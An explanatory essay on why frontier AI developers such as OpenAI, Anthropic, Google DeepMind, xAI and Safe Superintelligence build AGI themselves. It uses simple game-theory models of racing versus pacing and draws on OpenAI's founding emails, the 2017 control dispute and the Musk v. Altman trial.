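# Why frontier AI developers build it themselves, and how their motives drive competition

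## The companies at the frontier and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In December 2026, about five American companies and a larger, shifting group of Chinese ones fit that description. Most of them want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several want to go on to superintelligence, which would surpass people across a broad range of tasks. Many of their leaders have said publicly for years that they think the technology is extremely dangerous, even as they build it. A good part of the industry exists because people with that worry left one company to start another.

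### What counts as AGI, and as the frontier

AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% with tests that psychologists use on people.

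The choice matters because a system could meet one standard and miss the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the test-battery approach, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities. Systems from 2024 and 2025 fail that standard because, although they knew a great deal, they had severe gaps elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. Models have improved a lot since then, but the companies competing to reach AGI first still haven't agreed on what it is. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year.

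"Frontier" is easier to define, at least in law. California's legislators needed a boundary they could enforce, so they based it on computing power. Their act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Computing power is a crude measure of capability, because a developer can use that much on a mediocre model, and a more efficient one can get close to the frontier with less. The legislators seem to have expected the definitions to need revision, because they told a state department to review them every year.

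### The developers and where they came from

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three companies: OpenAI; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini. Two other American companies are trying to join them. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, spent 14 months rebuilding its AI leadership before releasing a model called Muse Wonder in October. Its executives say the model is level with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

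China's developers are more numerous and have more unusual origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, as Gul recounts, while Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup and Alibaba and ByteDance are large internet companies. Their standing against the leading models changes within months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which put the possible lag at up to nine months. Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring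 in the meantime, which may explain some of the drop.

Neolabs are recently founded AI research companies, mostly started by people who left an established developer. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had put a commercial product on sale. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* explained that investors fund them anyway because they hope to find the next OpenAI, which also started as a research lab.

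Most of the well-known American companies descend from two organisations. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Contrary Research traces the departures that produced Anthropic, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) traces those of 2024. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) traces David Silver's path.

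| Who left | Which organisation | When | What they founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | 2018 | xAI (2023), now SpaceXAI |
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others | OpenAI | from December 2020 | Anthropic (2021) |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence (June 2024) |
| Mira Murati | OpenAI | September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab (2025) |
| Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta | Anthropic | December 2025 | Mirendil |
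| David Silver | Google DeepMind | by January 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence |
| Jeff Dean | Google | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |

The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* describes Mirendil as a company for research in fields like biology and materials science. Mirendil is a small entrant, but researchers are now leaving Anthropic, the most successful breakaway from OpenAI, to start their own companies.

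### Customers, researchers, chips and capital

Customers switch models quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reported that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long, and that Anthropic told investors more than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. A developer that skips a generation can therefore lose most of its sales quickly. Prices are also falling. The research company Morningstar estimates that the cost of having AI process a fixed amount of text, at a fixed level of performance, fell 97% in under two years. Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) cited a test in which one complex task cost $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and three cents with a DeepSeek model. Even so, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the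 money spent in August 2026 on Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, although freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text.

Few people can build these models, and companies bid against each other to hire them. In 2025 Meta offered researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, and in at least two cases $1 billion. By that August it had hired at least 18 people from OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*. Neolabs can also lose staff quickly. In January 2026 several of Murati's colleagues left Thinking Machines, some to return to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took their departures as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones.

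Training also takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers. That equals nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, or about six years at its third-quarter pace. Up to $120.5 billion of its spending goes to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported from the prospectus. Chinese developers have the money for chips but often cannot get them because American export controls keep the best ones out of reach. Huawei's next AI chip will perform about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's.

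Buying chips on this scale requires outside capital, and going first helps here too. When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing before OpenAI, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the benefit as an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Rivals also finance one another. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), and it is also investing in Dean's Discovery Loop.

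### Why being first might matter more here

In an ordinary market, rivals can usually erode the first seller's advantage by copying its product. The AI market has looked fairly similar. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that openly available models are only about four months behind closed ones on average.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help, could change this. Suppose, for illustration, that a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months late. If capability doubles every year, the follower has about 71% of the leader's capability. If automated AI researchers cut the doubling time to three months, the follower has 25%, and at a doubling time of one month it has under 2%. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader makes far more progress in that time. A company or government that far ahead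 might be able to make its position permanent. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, presumably had something like this in mind when he said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

How much of this has begun is in dispute. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, though AI already speeds up parts of its research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build AI. Business Standard reported both views. Other factors help followers keep up, such as distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one. The extra value of being first is therefore a forecast that may be wrong, but companies plan around it anyway. In *Anthropic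 Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz takes self-improvement to be the core of the business plan and concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

### Racing, pacing and two small games

Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might arrive first. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Several of the industry's leaders called for pacing in September 2026. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why a company might favour pacing and race anyway.

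The pairs of numbers below are invented results for two developers, A and B. A's result comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, when they could both have had 3 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If A slowed down by itself, it would drop from 2 to 1. Both pacing is not an equilibrium, since either company could move from 3 to 4 by speeding up. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pace. For both to pace, somebody has to change the payoffs,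 for instance with a penalty for racing.

If racing past a cautious rival is bad for the racer too, because an AI disaster would hit the company that caused it along with everyone else, both 4s in the table become 2s. The best reply to pacing is now to pace (3 beats 2), and the best reply to racing is still to race (2 beats 1). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and which one the companies reach depends almost entirely on whether they trust each other to pace. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 2 either way, so A does better by pacing if *p* is above one half.

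Executives who favour slowing down provided that everyone does it are describing something like the second game. But developers need not all see the same payoffs. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the calls for a slowdown on the ground that AI can be "engineered with normal guardrails". A player who believes that has no reason to replace the 4 with a 2. If that player faces one who fears disaster, it will race regardless, and the one who fears disaster must choose between payoffs of 1 and 2.

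### The puzzle

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stretch before AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. Two of OpenAI's founders and two of its senior executives have started rival companies.

The people building frontier AI are often those who worry most about its dangers. Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the kind of technology it was raising money to build. Prospectuses routinely list everything that could go wrong, so that warning proves little on its own. A statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is harder to attribute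 to legal caution. He wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%, and that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Money and ambition must be part of why such people build frontier AI anyway. The founders themselves usually say that somebody will build it, and that it had better be somebody careful. But every founder who acts on that reason adds a company to the field, which gives the existing companies one more rival that might build it first.

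## The argument that it is better to build it oneself

Somebody who thinks AGI might kill everyone has an obvious reason not to build it. Founders who think so and build it anyway usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. Who builds it, and how, changes the outcome.
3. We would do it better than the likely alternative.
4. Only those at the frontier have influence over how it goes.

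Therefore we should build it.

People give much the same reason for taking a post in a corrupt government. They say that someone will hold it, so it had better be someone honest.

### What each premise contributes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that other developers are certain to build AGI and that theirs has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful newcomer's AGI would have only a 10% chance, and if the newcomer enters the field, there is a 25% chance that its system is the one that decides the outcome. Entering would then lower the overall risk from 20% to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%, or 17.5%. In general, if *r* is the others' risk, *s* the newcomer's and *p* its chance of deciding the outcome, entering lowers the risk by *p*(*r* − *s*). With everyone's life at stake, 2.5 percentage points is a lot, and a founder who believed these numbers would have a strong reason to start a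 company.

The calculation so far assumes that somebody will build AGI anyway. If there is only an even chance that anybody builds it without the newcomer, and the newcomer's entry makes it certain, then staying out gives a risk of 10% and entering still gives 17.5%. On these numbers, entering lowers the risk only if the others were more than 87.5% likely to build AGI by themselves, so the founder's argument needs AGI to be close to inevitable, not just likely. Entering may also make AGI arrive sooner. If it would have come ten years later without the newcomer, safety researchers lose ten years of working time.

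If it makes no difference to safety who builds AGI, *r* equals *s* and the newcomer does not reduce the risk. This would be the case if safety were so easy that every developer would manage it, or so hard that none would. A founder might still want money or glory, but could not justify building AGI as a way to protect people.

A newcomer that is only as careful as the others also does nothing to reduce the risk, and a less careful one increases it. If its own risk were 30%, its entry would raise the overall risk to 22.5%. Founders have a stake in this comparison, and if two founders each think the other is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong.

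The argument depends on the premise that people who build AI have more influence over it than outsiders do. If outsiders could do as much through laws, independent research or protest, someone who accepted the rest of the argument could lobby for a strict law instead of becoming a developer. People mean different things by influence. Some think that whoever builds advanced AI first will decide what happens. Others think that safety research needs the most capable models, or that rivals will copy a careful company if it succeeds, as in Anthropic's "race to the top".

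*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, lists several circumstances that might make building it reasonable, including a less careful lab that would otherwise come first, competition from China, and the need to experiment on big models before bigger ones arrive. The post urges companies to say which of these they have in mind, and which "specific, verifiable observations" would make them consider stopping. That seems fair, because the argument depends on circumstances that can change. One commenter replied that OpenAI had already published its reasons for building AGI, but conceded that it had not discussed what would make it stop. Another thought that a company admitting to a 10% chance of mass death would lose customers to one that dismissed the subject as fearmongering. A third pointed out that Dario Amodei had publicly given a figure of about 25% without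 any visible loss to Anthropic.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The calculation above assumed that the other developers' risk would be 20% whether or not the newcomer entered. If a new rival makes them hurry and their risk rises to 24%, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had not entered.

### The emails that led to OpenAI

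OpenAI's founders put most of this argument in writing before the organisation existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

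Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He thought it could get many of the fifty or so best researchers. They would earn startup-like pay if it worked, and the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. He said they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

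Altman didn't explain why he thought AI couldn't be stopped. He also named Google as the alternative without saying what was wrong with it, presumably because Musk already had objections. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, but its founders sold to Google. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Musk stayed bitter about the sale and began calling Demis Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game of that name. Musk was also alarmed by Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

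Altman's email of 24 June 2015 explained how a different builder would make things better, which the first email had not done. The lab would try to build a general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman thought a future with power spread out this way looked the safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". The project would start with seven to ten people, under a board of Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five board members would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

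The plan for a distributed future therefore began with five rich men deciding what was good for the world. Concentrating power this way is compatible with distributing it later if the five could be relied on to give it away, but that depends heavily on their being the right people. By September 2017, two of OpenAI's other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, were worried that Musk might end up with absolute control.

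Musk expressed his fears most plainly in February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later, when Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to go higher. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

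### What was motive and what was persuasion

A founder who wants money, staff or public goodwill has reason to sound high-minded, so some of these messages are better evidence of motive than others. Altman's first email was a pitch to Musk, a possible backer who was known to dislike Google. It shows which argument Altman expected to persuade Musk, but it is weaker evidence of Altman's own motives. His colleagues also had doubts about those motives, and during the 2017 dispute Sutskever and Brockman asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

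Musk's February email about pay is more convincing. He was writing to an ally who already agreed with him, and his conclusion that OpenAI should pay whatever it took was likely to cost him money. His probability estimate deserves less trust because he said in the same message that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That approach makes a rival look closer to AGI than the evidence warrants, though it may be sensible in business. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

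The founders wrote their public announcement largely to recruit people, and said so in private. In November 2015 Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning". He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk also wanted a version for the general public, because he thought public support would be valuable. He wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. When the case came to trial, Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, put Musk's donations at $38 million or more. While editing the opening paragraphs in December, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent".

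The message that helped OpenAI recruit may also have been sincere. The December drafts said that AI should extend individual human wills and that its power should not be concentrated in a few hands, which is close to what Altman had written privately in June. It is less clear how sincere the commitment to openness was. In January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's, whose name is redacted in the court file, warned him that publishing AI research freely might increase the danger. If there were a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very rapidly once it reaches a certain level, an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use the published work to build an unsafe AI first. Sutskever largely accepted this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". They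 didn't keep this entirely to themselves, since two months later Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology.

Altman's handling of regulation is harder to interpret. In June 2015 he was planning a public letter about it, which he proposed to release once the lab was under way, along with some thoughts on the constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter by then. He may have been right, since a warning from people who build AI may well carry more weight than one from outsiders. But this was an odd order for anyone who thought regulation might make the lab unnecessary. Altman seems to have treated the lab as already decided and regulation as something to add later.

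Some of the researchers accepted less money to join OpenAI. Brockman's notes from February 2016 record that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one founding member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's founding team got $275,000 and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because the stake might have become valuable and a new lab with famous backers is an attractive place to work, but it is still better evidence of motive than a mission statement.

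Musk testified at the trial in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", as Roytburg reported, but the dates don't fit very well. Rivlin (2025) places the argument with Page in the summer of 2015, and Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, have Page among the guests at Musk's birthday party that July. Altman had already proposed the lab in May, and Musk had agreed to the outline in June. The quarrel may well have hardened Musk's resolve, but it probably didn't start the project. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the lawsuit was "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle and now ran a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, it did not rule on the merits of his complaint, so the trial didn't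 settle whether the founders meant what they wrote.

The journalist Cade Metz, one of the reporters on *Ego, fear and money*, sees ambition, ego and a desire for influence behind the argument. Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines* quotes him as saying of the builders, "They believe they alone can build AI safely." He adds that this belief gives them a reason to race ahead. He is probably right about the ambition, but that doesn't show the belief is insincere. A person's desire to be important can help convince them that the world needs them to be.

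### DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind came first, so its founders had no frontrunner to overtake. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis on a stage in San Francisco in August 2010, hesitating before saying "AGI" aloud. The motive Hassabis gives is mostly curiosity, which requires none of the argument's four premises. He told Mallaby, in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, that the "true reason" to build AI was to get closer to "what might be called God", the intelligence that may have designed everything around us.

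Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was already worried about safety in 2011, when he called AI his number one risk for the century. He doubted that anyone could work out how to make a human-level AI safe without first understanding how it would work. That is a reason for people concerned about safety to help build it. He also feared that an arms race might follow if companies or governments began to panic in secret.

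Hassabis stressed *how* AGI should come about. According to *Book review*, he shared the view that a "singleton", a single project with no competitors, offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined a group of elite scientists finishing the work together in a secluded research centre. This is very likely what Musk had in mind when he complained of one mind ruling the world. Both men thought it mattered enormously who built AGI and how, but Hassabis thought competition between projects would be dangerous, while Musk feared a single dominant project. Musk acted on his view, which made Hassabis's plan impossible. Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, had sat in on a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard there to double-cross him.

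By 2023 Musk was applying the argument to OpenAI as well. CMSWire reported that he saw his new company, xAI, as an alternative to both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its official mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (McBride, 2023), which, like Hassabis's remark about God, is not about safety. But at the launch Musk gave nearly the whole argument. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) quotes him as saying that it looked as though AGI was going to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator couldn't do much to influence the outcome. He also didn't want one company to dominate AI.

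Musk relied mainly on the arguments from inevitability and influence, and his case that he would build AI better was thin. He wanted a "maximally curious", truth-seeking AI, on the theory that a superintelligence would keep humanity around because people are more interesting than moons and asteroids. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) brought up a short story in which a supercomputer wipes out humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. An AI could find people fascinating and still treat them very badly. Musk didn't want to simply program morality into the AI because somebody would have to choose whose morality, and the result might flip into its opposite. That is a real difficulty, but making the AI curious doesn't solve it.

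Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever had co-written a company blog post admitting that nobody yet had a way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence is within reach*, Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, focuses on why this company would build superintelligence well. The company would have no product cycles to distract it, and its business model would shield safety from "short-term commercial pressures". It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement mentions no rival and doesn't argue that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway.

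In that sentence, the company promises both speed and caution but gives no way to tell whether safety is ahead. It also does not say what it would do if a less careful competitor were about to finish first. A company that expected to have influence only if it won would find it very hard to slow down then, when the promise would matter most.

### Calling for a pause, and walking away

Musk rejected the argument too, at least in public, for a few months. In March 2023 he and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Fortune (2023) quotes its statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection applies even to a founder who would do it better, because that founder still has no authority to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

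Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada earlier in the month that the letter appeared (Sriram, Mehta and colleagues, 2023). In a May email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he told a Twitter executive that it was necessary to buy the chips used to train AI and that xAI would be responsible for paying for them. He launched xAI in July, before the six months he had asked for were up.

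This looks like hypocrisy, and a pause would have helped a latecomer catch up, but Musk's actions may have been consistent. The letter concerned only models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and xAI had nothing close to that. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reported that Musk said on launch day he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Someone can prefer a general halt and still build when no halt comes, like a player in the coordination game who would pace if the others did but expects them to race. Musk's preference for a pause would be easier to believe if he had waited to see whether the letter worked.

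People who resign from a frontier developer refuse to take part regardless of what others do. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around AGI, and he later published forecasts of where the technology was heading. Both evidently thought they could do more good outside a frontier company, which contradicts the premise about influence. Sutskever, however, left one developer and started another, so he still accepted the argument for building it oneself but had changed his mind about which company should do it.

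Hinton had never put much weight on the argument. According to *Book review*, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, he replied, "I could give you the usual arguments", and then admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

If the people most worried about AI refuse to build it, people who worry less will, so many worried people join frontier developers. The philosopher Bernard Williams described the same dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work and detests chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with much more zeal. Williams accepted that George's refusal might well leave the world with more of these weapons. He still thought this did not settle the matter, because it ignored the fact that George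 himself would be making them.

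## Why founders want an organisation of their own

The argument for building AGI oneself, if sound, implies that careful people should work at the frontier, but not that each of them should start a company. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Dario Amodei all helped to build OpenAI and said they wanted AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, but they now run four competing companies. If they had stayed together, they would have had more chips and more good researchers in one place, and none would have had to race the others.

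People who share a goal might still part over control, distrust, scientific conviction, or money and status, and we would expect each motive to lead to different behaviour. Founders who want control would be glad to join forces as long as they are in charge. Founders who distrust their colleagues would leave after particular quarrels, take the people they trust with them, and refuse to stay even if offered good terms. Founders with a scientific conviction would leave when their employer neglects a method they believe in, and their new company's research would differ from the old one's. Founders who mainly want money and status would leave when investors pay well for it, and would argue about shares and credit. One person can easily have all four motives.

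### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, although Musk suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. By early 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for AGI. Their research on Dota 2, a competitive video game, was using far more computing power than they had expected. In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he guessed that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published his email, and most of those quoted below, while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose emails that helped its case, but their meaning is fairly clear.

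That month Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project later, with question marks in place of a date. On 11 August OpenAI's system beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over who would run the new company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50–60% of the shares. In mid-September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. With sixteen directors, his four would have a quarter of the votes.

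However, under the same proposal a new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two could therefore block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board small and his majority intact for as long as he liked. He wrote that he was very tired and didn't want to overcomplicate things, so he may not have noticed this.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to commit themselves when they realised they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they feared he would keep that control whatever he intended now. They reminded him that he was afraid of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said it was a bad idea to build something in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that their greatest power was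 their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual.

Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the time stamps. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He told them they could go and do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup.

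Musk then argued for folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which by OpenAI's account would have provided a billion-dollar budget immediately. The others did not want to work there. On 31 January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm after all, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped what investors could earn.

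Musk acted like someone who wanted control. He supported a for-profit company that he would run, ended the talks when he couldn't run it, and then proposed a merger with a company he already ran. Sutskever and Brockman seem to have been motivated more by distrust. In the email that led Musk to end the talks, they offered to give up their shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. But they also admitted that they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier because they had been thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years.

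### What the trial added

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 and produced hundreds of pages of private documents and much testimony that was unflattering to everyone involved.

Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant and had a strong motive to tell the story this way. Musk said that he had been by far the biggest backer and thought his share should reflect that. He also said that he lost confidence in the other two during these negotiations.

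Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal. In 2017 Brockman called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman* that Brockman thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics". In November he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie".

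Musk saw this as proof of deceit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and argued that Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for staying a nonprofit, and rejected them to avoid misleading him. The longer extracts partly support that. Brockman worried that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and his second choice was a well-funded nonprofit, behind a for-profit with a suitable control structure and ahead of quitting. But he also wrote, in a passage OpenAI itself published, "the true answer is that we want him out".

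Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reported that he had invested none of his own money and had never made a $100,000 donation he had planned. In 2017 Altman had given him a stake in Altman's family office, then worth $10 million. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* quotes an email in which the head of Musk's family office warned that Brockman would "have a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Brockman answered that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission". According to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026), he pointed out that he received his shares in 2018, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would ever make money.

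Altman's colleagues had distrusted him too. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board fired him in November 2023, and that he had gathered evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying". His document was 52 pages long. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he considered Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Altman returned within five days, after employees protested, and Sutskever voted to bring him back.

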